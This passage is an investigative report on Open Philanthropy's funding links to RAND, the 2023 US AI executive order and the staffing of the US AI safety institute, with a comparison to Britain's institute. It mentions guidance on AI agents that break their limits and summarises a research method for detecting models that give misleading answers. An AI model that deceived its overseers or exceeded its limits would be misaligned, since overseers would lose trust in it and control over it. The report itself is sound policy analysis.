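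Later gifts came to at least $11 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records $2.5 million in April 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records the same amount in May 2025. In between, the foundation gave $6 million for a single RAND centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so these gifts were a small part of its income, but probably a much larger part of the money it could freely spend on AI.

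President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, so the April gift could have paid for much of the drafting, but the October gift can hardly have done so.

Politico reported RAND's role that December, and Senator Ted Cruz summarised the report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's summary, Matheny told RAND's staff days before the signing that they had helped the White House with the draft. A senior information scientist, evidently Jeff Alstott, and some of his colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on the safety and security of AI.

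RAND described a smaller role. A spokesperson told Politico that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and in 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements don't necessarily conflict with Politico's report, since Matheny could have left the work to Alstott and a recommendation can take the form of a draft paragraph. Nobody outside has seen how much of RAND's wording made it into the order.

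### What RAND asked for and what the order did

Cruz wrote that the order captured all six recommendations that Alstott had given Congress six weeks earlier. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) numbers the recommendations, so the claim is easy to check. The table combines his two recommendations on synthetic genes.

| Alstott's recommendation | The executive order |
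|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them | Owners had to report clusters; planned identity checks covered only foreign customers of cloud companies |
| Developers of frontier models must protect them from theft | Developers had to report their security measures, with no minimum standard |
| Independent assessors must test frontier models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers had to report the results of safety tests; nobody could block a release |
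| Companies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No general safe harbour |
| Gene synthesis companies must check their customers and screen orders for pathogens | A screening framework, binding mainly on researchers with federal money |

The order took up five of Alstott's subjects and weakened his proposals on most of them, so "all six" is too strong. The closest match is the threshold of 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) used in training a model, which was several times more than any existing system had needed. Alstott suggested that the security rules could start above that threshold, and the order used it for its reporting rules. Two documents six weeks apart would not often contain the same figure by coincidence. RAND may have given the number to the White House, but Alstott had worked at the White House and may equally have known which number officials were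 considering.

Most of these provisions had little to do with the institute. The power to require reports on training runs and computing clusters belonged to the Department of Commerce, which assigned it to its export control bureau. NIST got the testing work. Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, the surviving version of a March 2024 VentureBeat article, lists among NIST's tasks an initiative for "evaluating and auditing capabilities" of AI and guidelines for red teaming. Alstott did not propose any role for NIST. His closest proposal was for independent assessments, but he wanted a mandatory review like the Federal Aviation Administration's before a rocket launch.

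RAND may still have worked on the NIST paragraphs, which were also in section 4. The drafts would show whether it did, but they are presidential records, which the public can't request under the Freedom of Information Act until January 2030, five years after Biden left office.

### Where the ideas came from

Alstott's list resembles one that Luke Muehlhauser published in a blog post on Open Philanthropy's website in April 2023, the month of the first RAND gift that year. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) proposes that the government license large computing clusters and frontier models, impose security requirements, require tests by independent auditors and let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Four of Alstott's six recommendations closely resemble ideas in the post. The two on gene synthesis do not, though biosecurity is another of the foundation's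 focus areas.

Muehlhauser also recommended the October gift to RAND and sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares. These ties do not by themselves show that his list became policy because the foundation funded a think tank. He presented the ideas as personal opinions, not the foundation's, and wrote that none were original to him. Other groups were also sending similar proposals to the White House science office, which had asked for public comments that May. GovAI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)* urged the government to make developers report training runs above a threshold and to make computing companies identify their largest customers. CNAS's *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023), from a national security think tank, recommended risk assessments and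 evaluations before a frontier model's release.

These groups are only partly independent of one another. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and CNAS have also received money from Open Philanthropy. An official who read all the submissions might have thought that several separate institutions had reached the same view, although one donor had supported each of them.

Even so, the donor does not seem to have changed what RAND's president believed. Matheny (2023) warned senators about AI and the design of advanced biological weapons in March, a month before the gift. The foundation said it gave its support because Matheny's earlier work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. As the Washington Examiner noted in its article on Matheny's hiring of Ben Buchanan, donors often support people who already agree with them, which can still make the donors'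 preferences more prominent in policy discussions. That seems to describe RAND's case best. The money probably paid for more researchers to spend more time on a view that Matheny and Alstott already held.

### The House Science Committee's letter

Members of Congress from both parties worried instead about the quality of the research the institute might fund. On 14 December 2023 the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four subcommittee leaders wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They asked NIST to award research money transparently, hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists and brief the committee on its plans (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

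The members called the field's findings "often self-referential" and complained that researchers disagreed even about its scope and definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) lists the mistakes they wanted NIST to avoid, such as paying for evaluations that lack validity or for research that companies keep secret. The members also warned against rushing, since good tests of language models could take years to develop.

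The letter did not name RAND, but DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) pointed out that the members had illustrated their complaint with a link to a RAND report on AI and biological attacks. VentureBeat, drawing on Politico's coverage, wrote that the members were "particularly concerned" about a planned research partnership between NIST and RAND. The plan may well have existed, but VentureBeat's sentence overstates what the members wrote.

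They had a point about the RAND report, which was an interim paper published before the results of the experiment it described. The results, which RAND published in January 2024, showed that teams using a language model to plan a fictional biological attack did not produce significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. The finding applies only to the models of 2023, but it was evidence against one of the main worries of RAND's donor, and a think tank that simply served the donor would have been reluctant to publish it.

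NIST was not saying whom it would fund, although it had reportedly engaged two groups, and it does not seem to have published a reply to the letter. Two of the signatories, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, still supported the institute and led the request for its first funding two months later. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* credits Obernolte with trying to establish it through an appropriations bill. The criticism also appealed to Data & Society, a research group with very different priorities, including civil rights. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter when it told NIST that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity.

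The institute did eventually partner with RAND. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed RAND as a partner alongside METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the company Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon University and others. More than 290 other organisations belonged to the institute's consortium. The partnership agreements covered data sharing and cooperative research. Under a cooperative research agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, so the slides are not evidence of the undisclosed awards that the committee feared. The slides also date from more than a year into the Trump administration, which could have ended the arrangement.

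### Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, two months after his letter to the Department of Commerce about staff on loan. He asked RAND to explain its part in the order and to identify everyone there who had worked on it or advised the government about it. He also asked for the names of anyone whose work at RAND had been paid for by another organisation since January 2021. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) counts five requests in all, including one for a list of meetings. RAND had until 27 September to reply, and any answers it gave do not seem to be public.

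Cruz's letter is roughly right about the money. He put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts at $16 million, and noted that Matheny sat on the board of Horizon, which places fellows at RAND. But he wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies, but neither owned or ran it.

Cruz's larger argument was that the order was a plan to control speech, and that RAND had helped to write it because RAND had already worked on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. This conflicts with his own evidence. Alstott's six recommendations are about computer chips, stolen models, safety tests and synthetic genes, and none mentions misinformation. If RAND wrote section 4 from that list, as Cruz believed, it was not using that section to regulate speech.

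### The institute's agenda beside the foundation's

Open Philanthropy never published a work programme for the institute, so any comparison is approximate. Muehlhauser's list and the foundation's focus areas are the closest substitutes. For 2024, the table uses the executive order and official descriptions of the institute's work. For later years, it uses task lists from the Department of Commerce and NIST, and NIST's slides and recent guidance.

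| Subject | Foundation or Muehlhauser | Institute, 2024 | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Biosecurity a focus area | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Mainly stopping theft of models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Central | Part of the order's definition of risky models | Not listed | Guidance on AI agents that break their limits |
| Bias and privacy | Not on the list | In the wider order | Not listed | Not listed |
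| Standards | Mandatory tests and security rules | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Assessing Chinese AI | Not on the list | Not a main task | Yes | Yes |
| Licences and shutdown powers | Yes | No | No | No |

The best match is the testing of frontier models. Muehlhauser wanted extra safety tests for them, and the institute has run such tests under all three of its names. In 2024, the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* said part of NIST's task was to assess models' "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities with both civilian and military or criminal uses. The institute is now also drafting a guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives someone attempting a task. NIST says comments are open until February 2027.

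Loss of control has had a less steady place in the institute's work. It was central to the foundation's case for working on AI, and Muehlhauser treated existential risk from AI as "a plausible and urgent concern". In June 2025 the Department of Commerce told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cyber, biological and chemical dangers as examples, but not loss of control. The topic returned in October 2026 with the guidance on AI incidents. Muehlhauser's tenth idea was to require reporting of some incidents, and the guidance includes a voluntary version of this.

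Much of the current agenda is not on his list. In the March 2026 slides, the institute's first focus area is the adoption of AI throughout the economy. Others are tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. The institute was planning projects to lower the barriers to using AI in healthcare, finance and education. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These read much more like the wishes of industry and of politicians worried about China, though someone at Open Philanthropy might support any of them.

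Critics most often accuse this school of thought of crowding out work on bias and privacy. AGORA lists both among the aims of the 2023 order, but the order gave most of that work to other agencies and other parts of NIST. President Trump's instructions to NIST explain the absence of both subjects since 2025 more simply than donors' preferences do. In his AI Action Plan, he told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which the foundation hadn't asked for.

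The proposals that would have given the government the most control, such as licences for frontier models and switches to shut down computing clusters, never reached the institute. One of Muehlhauser's more ambitious suggestions was export controls on frontier models themselves. In 2026 the Trump administration briefly imposed such controls on two of Anthropic's models, though not through the institute.

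### How much can a match prove?

An overlap is informative only if it would be surprising without the donor. If an agency under Open Philanthropy's influence had a 95 per cent chance of testing models for cyberattacks, and an agency free of that influence had a 90 per cent chance, finding that the institute runs such tests would multiply the odds of influence by only 1.06. If the chances of working on remote shutdown were 20 per cent and 1 per cent respectively, finding that work would multiply the odds by 20. These figures are invented, but most of the institute's actual overlaps are like the first example. The 10^26 threshold, which was part of a reporting rule that ended when Trump revoked the order, is closer to the second.

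The change of government was a rough test of how much the agenda depended on its original supporters. The new administration had no sympathy for effective altruism and was willing to cut what it disliked. It removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept the work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. This may be partly because small offices tend to keep doing what their staff know how to do, and Paul Christiano was still advising the institute. But the department wrote a new list of tasks in 2025 and could have left those subjects out.

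National security is the most convincing of the other explanations. On 23 May 2025, eleven days before Lutnick announced the new name, the two parties' leaders on the House China Committee (2025) urged him to expand the institute's role because the country needed to understand China's progress in AI. The institute also chairs a task force on testing AI for national security risks. Its other members are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons long before Open Philanthropy existed. RAND contributed the narrower argument that AI models could make such weapons easier to use.

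Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also supports the institute's testing. GovExec (2026) reported that he sees a "very important role" for the institute and NIST. He is listed as a member of Horizon's board, which makes his view less independent, but he has worked for Trump in both terms and is unlikely to owe his position to Open Philanthropy.

AI companies had their own reasons to want a testing office. A voluntary tester that shares its results in confidence is useful to a developer and can't stop it from selling its products. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in 2024 to work together on evaluating models' capabilities and risks, and NIST planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. In July 2024, 50 organisations sent a letter asking the Senate to make the institute permanent by law. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced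 the letter together with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies.

The companies' interests fit the institute's lack of powers better than they fit the dangers it chose to work on, and the companies don't all want the same thing. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied the president not to sign a planned order on government testing. Trump did sign an order in 2026 that made such testing voluntary, and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to him, welcomed it.

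Britain is a weaker candidate. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to align their methods of evaluating AI models, and the British institute was still a partner in March 2026. Cruz objected to this agreement too, complaining in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) that the administration was coordinating with Britain and the European Union without explicit direction from Congress. Within a few months he had blamed AI policy on technology companies, a donor, a think tank and foreign governments. All of them could have had some influence, but the longer the list, the less of the agenda any one of them can explain. The agreement with Britain probably affected how the institute ran its tests more than which subjects it chose, since the executive order had already set those.

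Finally, officials changed their minds because of what the models could do. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) attributed the administration's new interest in oversight to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Mythos explains why officials who had mocked AI safety came to want more testing, and they would have done so whoever had paid for the early research. It can't explain the June 2025 task list, which came out almost a year earlier.

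Donors may have had a more lasting effect on the institute's methods, because an office this small can't invent every test it needs. The March 2026 slides list access to private benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) as a benefit of the institute's agreements with outside groups. Those groups include RAND, a grantee, and METR, which grew out of one. If a benchmark measures how well a model answers questions about viruses but not whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory, the institute may unintentionally overestimate the danger. NIST could let outsiders check for donor influence by publishing which benchmarks it used in each evaluation, who wrote them and who paid for their development.

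## What happened to the staff after the change of administration?

Some ties to Open Philanthropy remained at the institute after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Paul Christiano stayed on as an adviser, and in April 2026 the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns as director. The foundation had helped pay for Burns's doctoral studies. He was out of the post within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. Too few recent recruits have public profiles for outsiders to tell whether the share with ties to the foundation has risen or fallen.

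The change of administration is still a rough test of why the government hired people with those ties. If the Biden administration hired them as a favour to donors, the hiring should have stopped under a White House that owed the donors nothing and disliked their ideas. If the government hired them because few other people could do the work, it should have kept hiring some of them whoever was president.

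### Who left and who stayed

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025 and later took a job at Anthropic. Rob Reich had returned to Stanford in January, after the nine months he had planned. Adam Russell is now on loan to the National Science Foundation. Christiano was still a senior technical adviser in September 2026. Reich and Christiano are the two original leaders with ties to the foundation, and Christiano seems to have stayed longer than at least two of the five with no known ties.

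In February 2025 Axios reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firing of probationary employees, who made up most of the staff because the office was new. A week earlier, at a Paris summit to which the institute's employees were not invited, Vice President Vance had said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety."

Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or because new employees were the easiest to fire. The second explanation fits the other targets better. The same cuts threatened more than half of the staff of CHIPS for America, which subsidises semiconductor factories and has nothing to do with AI safety donors. Probation depends on length of service, so the cuts would have affected a new software engineer from industry as much as a new hire from a grantee. Even if the whole staff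 had left, that would not have shown who had funded their careers.

It is unclear how many people at the institute lost their jobs. Some other agencies had dismissed staff and then brought them back. The institute kept or rebuilt enough technical capacity to publish an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September, so the cuts cannot have left it without staff for long.

The layoffs during the October 2025 government shutdown seem not to have included anyone at the institute. The White House budget office counted about 600 layoffs across the Department of Commerce, while a department official put the number closer to 440. According to Axios, fewer than 40 were at NIST, in a programme that helps small manufacturers and another that promotes good management. A judge temporarily blocked the firings.

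By the end of the year the institute was recruiting again. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) describes a notice of 19 December that invited engineers, biologists and measurement specialists to apply. The institute needed people to carry out its seventeen tasks under the president's AI Action Plan. It offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. The last two could bring in people paid from outside the government, so the new administration had left open the kind of route that Senator Ted Cruz complained about in 2024.

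### The four-day director

Burns is a machine learning researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. There are two accounts of how he lost the job.

According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the administration asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he was director for four days. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder account on 23 April. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had picked Burns but selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still in "the onboarding process". A note at the end of the article says that an earlier version had stated that Burns would leave the institute.

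These accounts may differ less than they seem to. A new official spends much of the first week on paperwork and briefings, so Burns could have formally been the director before he started doing the job. The department also had a reason to describe him as a candidate, since dropping a candidate is less embarrassing than dismissing a director in his first week. Its official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, which does not contradict the Post's account of the motive.

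The motive is plausible because the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". But the government did not treat Anthropic consistently. Mitchell's article cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the company's newest model, Mythos Preview, which was available to only about 40 organisations.

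It is hard to believe that nobody knew Burns had worked at Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile listed the company, and anyone hiring a person to test frontier models would look at their last job. Most likely, Commerce officials knew and did not mind, but the White House found out late and disapproved.

There was also a reasonable objection to Burns, unrelated to the Pentagon, that he would have been in charge of testing models made by Anthropic, his last employer. Federal ethics rules normally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. If Burns had been required to stay out of Anthropic's tests, he would have missed a good part of the institute's work. The department has not said whether this affected its decision.

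### Burns's tie to the foundation

Burns also had a direct tie to Open Philanthropy that MeriTalk, Straight Arrow News and Mitchell did not mention. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists him in the 2021 class of a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. The foundation chose the fellows from 397 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's long-term effects "a central focus of their research".

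The foundation's page gives the cost as about $1 million over five years for four researchers, but then lists five. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives $1.3 million for five, probably because someone joined the class late. The average is $250,000 to $260,000 per person, or about $50,000 a year. Burns probably received less than the full five-year amount, because he was working at Anthropic before the five years ended.

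The fellowship was supporting him when he co-wrote *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), according to its acknowledgements. The paper presents a method for finding out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, without relying on the model's own answer. It takes pairs of opposite statements and searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that marks one of each pair as true and the other as false. Averaged across several models, the method was right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the models' answers. An office that tests frontier models could use such a method if models began to give misleading answers, though Burns and his colleagues had not tried it on models that were actively lying.

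The acknowledgements also thank Christiano for discussions about the longer-term effects of the work. So Burns knew one of the institute's senior advisers more than three years before Commerce picked him. Christiano may well have recommended Burns, or at least spoken up for him, but there is no report that he did.

Burns is the first person at the institute with a confirmed direct tie to the foundation, and Trump's Department of Commerce chose him. The career claim is true in his case, since a donor paid for part of his training, but the salary claim is not, because the fellowship was for doctoral study. His selection is also some of the best available evidence for common judgement, because officials with no reason to please Open Philanthropy chose someone it had picked out five years earlier. But this is only one case, and if Christiano suggested him, the two judgements were not fully independent.

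The White House reportedly objected to Anthropic, not to the foundation, so his removal doesn't point the other way. Donors' links to federal AI staff were already in the news, as the Washington Examiner had published its investigation of Jason Matheny's hiring on 17 April. The Daily Signal also advertised a book about left-wing "dark money" in government beneath Mitchell's article. She would therefore have had good reason to mention the fellowship. Probably neither she nor the White House had noticed it, although it was on the foundation's website.

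A job at Anthropic is not itself a tie to a funder. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, but so were others, and a researcher's salary there is not a grant. The same is true of Burns's time at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy made a three-year grant to OpenAI in 2017, but Burns was just about to start his doctorate in 2021, so the money had almost certainly run out before he worked there.

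### Fall, Raman and the vacancy

Chris Fall was a much more conventional choice. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. He then spent more than three years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, adds that he was already advising the deputy secretary of commerce when he got the job. None of these biographies mentions money from Open Philanthropy, so his grade is "unknown".

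Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Quartz (2026) noted that nobody gave a reason and that the president's spokesperson declined to comment. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

The official's explanation is only partly convincing. In April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without suggesting that he was filling in. But Raman had taken office only on 30 June, so if he had already spent several weeks considering candidates, the search must have begun almost as soon as he arrived, before Fall's resignation became public.

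Fall resigned after the department's quarrel with Anthropic over export controls, which the department lifted after about two weeks. In her report on his exit, Mitchell quoted Anthropic's statement that the institute's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that was accurate, Fall's staff had reached a conclusion awkward for their own department. No published account connects this with his resignation.

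Straight Arrow News called Fall the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but named only Fall and Burns. The other may be Kelly, who had left seventeen months earlier.

Raman became acting director. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and he too counts as unknown.

In July the department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. On 9 November Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) still described an institute with no head and closer ties to the White House. By then the post had been vacant for sixteen weeks, longer than Fall held it. No later appointment has become public, so Raman is presumably still in charge, at least formally. The job's history probably made it harder to fill, since a strong candidate would have to give up a good salary for a post whose last two holders lasted four days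 and three months.

### Who decides what the institute may publish?

In June 2026 the White House showed its control over the institute. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The institute could still test models and share the results inside the government.

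President Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June. It lets companies give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release; an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. It also sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It assigns that work to the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to people who spoke to the Journal, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the institute already did.

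The Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) pointed out that Bessent had no direct responsibility for AI testing, but Amazon went to him with its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models.

The public objection came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator. In a letter of 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the institute continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He did not oppose the NSA's new role, and wanted the two agencies to work together.

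His letter seems to have had little effect. Euronews still reported in a November headline that the institute was producing no reports. The institute did publish its guidance on AI incidents in October, but it wrote that with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, and general advice to developers is less sensitive than a particular model's test results.

This episode is hard to reconcile with the view that the foundation's friends run the institute. The institute can't compel anyone to act, so its influence depends heavily on publication. A few officials took away its ability to publish within a week of the executive order, while Christiano was still advising the office. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute just days before, but the support of a leading AI company didn't protect it either.

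The episode is much weaker evidence about 2024, because an administration friendly to Open Philanthropy's ideas might have let the foundation's allies do more. The officials behind the order reportedly feared that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Open Philanthropy had funded work on the same dangers for years, so the order was not an attack on its ideas.

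### Did the mix of ties change?

At least five identifiable people joined or took charge of the institute after January 2025. Three are the directors. The fourth is Jodi Casabianca, a research scientist on the institute's applied systems team. NIST's *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026), a staff page created in June 2026, lists her as a federal employee and gives no earlier employer. The fifth is Jason Liang, the technical staff member who probably joined after 2024. His biography appears on the website of IFP, a think tank that has received money from Open Philanthropy, but it is uncertain whether he worked there before the institute hired him.

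| Person | Role | Tie to the foundation | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Director for a few days, April 2026 | Direct: doctoral fellowship | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Chris Fall | Director, April to July 2026 | Unknown | None found |
| Arvind Raman | Acting director from July 2026 | Unknown | None found |
| Jodi Casabianca | Research scientist | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jason Liang | Technical staff | Possibly organisational | Unknown |

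One of the five has a confirmed tie, or two if Liang's counts, compared with three of the nine people identified from the Biden period. The ties shifted in grade from organisational to direct, but only because of a single fellowship. No one in the newer group has a purely social tie on record, although such ties are the least likely to be documented.

Five people are far too few to detect even a large change. Suppose 30 per cent of the institute's recruits under Biden had ties. If nothing changed, the chance of finding exactly one tied person among five new recruits would be about 36 per cent. If the new administration had cut the rate in half, to 15 per cent, the chance would be about 39 per cent. So finding one is almost no evidence either way. Even finding none would have been weak evidence of a purge, because it would happen about 17 per cent of the time with no change.

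The five are also not a random sample. Three of them ran the office, and political reasons matter much more when the government chooses a director than when it hires an engineer.

Pay also makes the results hard to interpret. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, and researchers at the leading AI companies often earn several times that. The people most willing to take such a pay cut are those who think the work is unusually important, and many of them will have come through the fellowships and nonprofits that Open Philanthropy supports. The institute could therefore keep hiring people with ties to the foundation even if everyone in government were indifferent or mildly hostile to it. If the number of such staff fell, that might only mean that companies had made them better offers.

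The administration also gave the institute new work on China and AI adoption, which calls for different specialists, and was trying to shrink the whole federal workforce. Not everyone in the administration was hostile to the donors' network, since Kratsios was reportedly on Horizon's board. If the share of staff with ties had fallen sharply, it would therefore have been very hard to identify the cause.

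Two years is also a short time for a test of this kind, because most of the people qualified to test frontier models in 2025 and 2026 had trained while Open Philanthropy was one of the few funders in the field. A new president could not change that through hiring. Burns, for example, won his fellowship five years before Commerce chose him.

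## How do other governments' AI safety bodies compare?

Britain's AI Security Institute has about six to nine times the budget of the US institute. The British government pays its staff, but in 2023 it drew on many people and organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded. The US institute would therefore probably have hired some people with such ties even if no donor had helped pay a government salary. A shortage of experts explains these ties better than donor-funded salaries do, although officials in both countries may also have found them through the same circle of colleagues.

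### A body with its own money

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in start-up funding, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the then AI minister (Camrose, 2023). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute later that autumn. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

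The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year, or about $89 million. In October 2026 the UK government promised another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

Even with this money, the British body hired slowly at first. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, he found one frontier AI researcher in the department, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). A parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament put the number at 14 that autumn. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 in February and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The institute probably missed that target, since a later update from the AI Security Institute, apparently from the same year, counted just over 30. The institute now has more than 100 technical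 staff.

Pay was part of the difficulty. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The government has since offered higher pay, at least for the most senior jobs. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, a job advertisement from June 2026, offers £230,000 to £240,000. That is more than $300,000, while ordinary US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. The institute's *Director AISI* offers the director no more than £162,500. The chief research officer would therefore earn at least 40 per cent more than the person running the organisation, presumably because the government thinks scientists are much harder to find.

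### Hiring by exception

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the British institute asked for such exceptions in 2024. The institute was competing for people who expected to start work about a week after applying. The government also argued that it could not find the necessary skills among its existing staff.

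The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, agreed to "class approvals". These let the British institute fill certain types of post without separate approval for each person, provided it held several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on its hiring. The Commission later expanded the scheme and offered it to other organisations. The science department, DSIT, relied heavily on exceptions. In its *Response* to questions about its appointments, DSIT said many of the recent ones were technical staff at the British institute.

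The British regulator's appointment route favours people who already know the right officials, as do the staff loans that American agencies arrange through professional contacts. But the regulator set the conditions in advance and publishes the names of senior appointees, whereas the US government has no complete list of people on loan.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people who joined the British institute, all on 24-month appointments. Seven have "engineer" or "engineering" in their job titles, and another is the chief information security officer. The list doesn't give their previous employers. At least one, Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment, had worked for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has funded. Nobody seems to have published a count of such ties among the other 14.

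### Who joined in 2023?

The two 2023 progress reports list nine people who led, joined or were about to join the Taskforce, and seven members of its advisory board. At least four of the 16 had documented ties to Open Philanthropy.

The most familiar adviser is Paul Christiano, who sat on the British advisory board about seven months before Gina Raimondo announced his job at NIST. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, was another adviser. He directed Mila, a Montreal institute that had received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy.

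David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who helped plan the Taskforce's research, had the best-documented funding. The Citizens (2023), a journalism nonprofit, itemised $2.34 million from funders linked to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy provided $1.25 million of this, and most of the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fourth was Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI and later became the British institute's chief technology officer. She had earlier helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy also supports.

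The other 12 count as unknown. Three were senior national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Another, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, chaired the body that represents Britain's medical colleges. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's office. Two more, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, were joining on secondment from their own nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. The Taskforce did not say who would pay them, so the salary claim is unresolved for these two.

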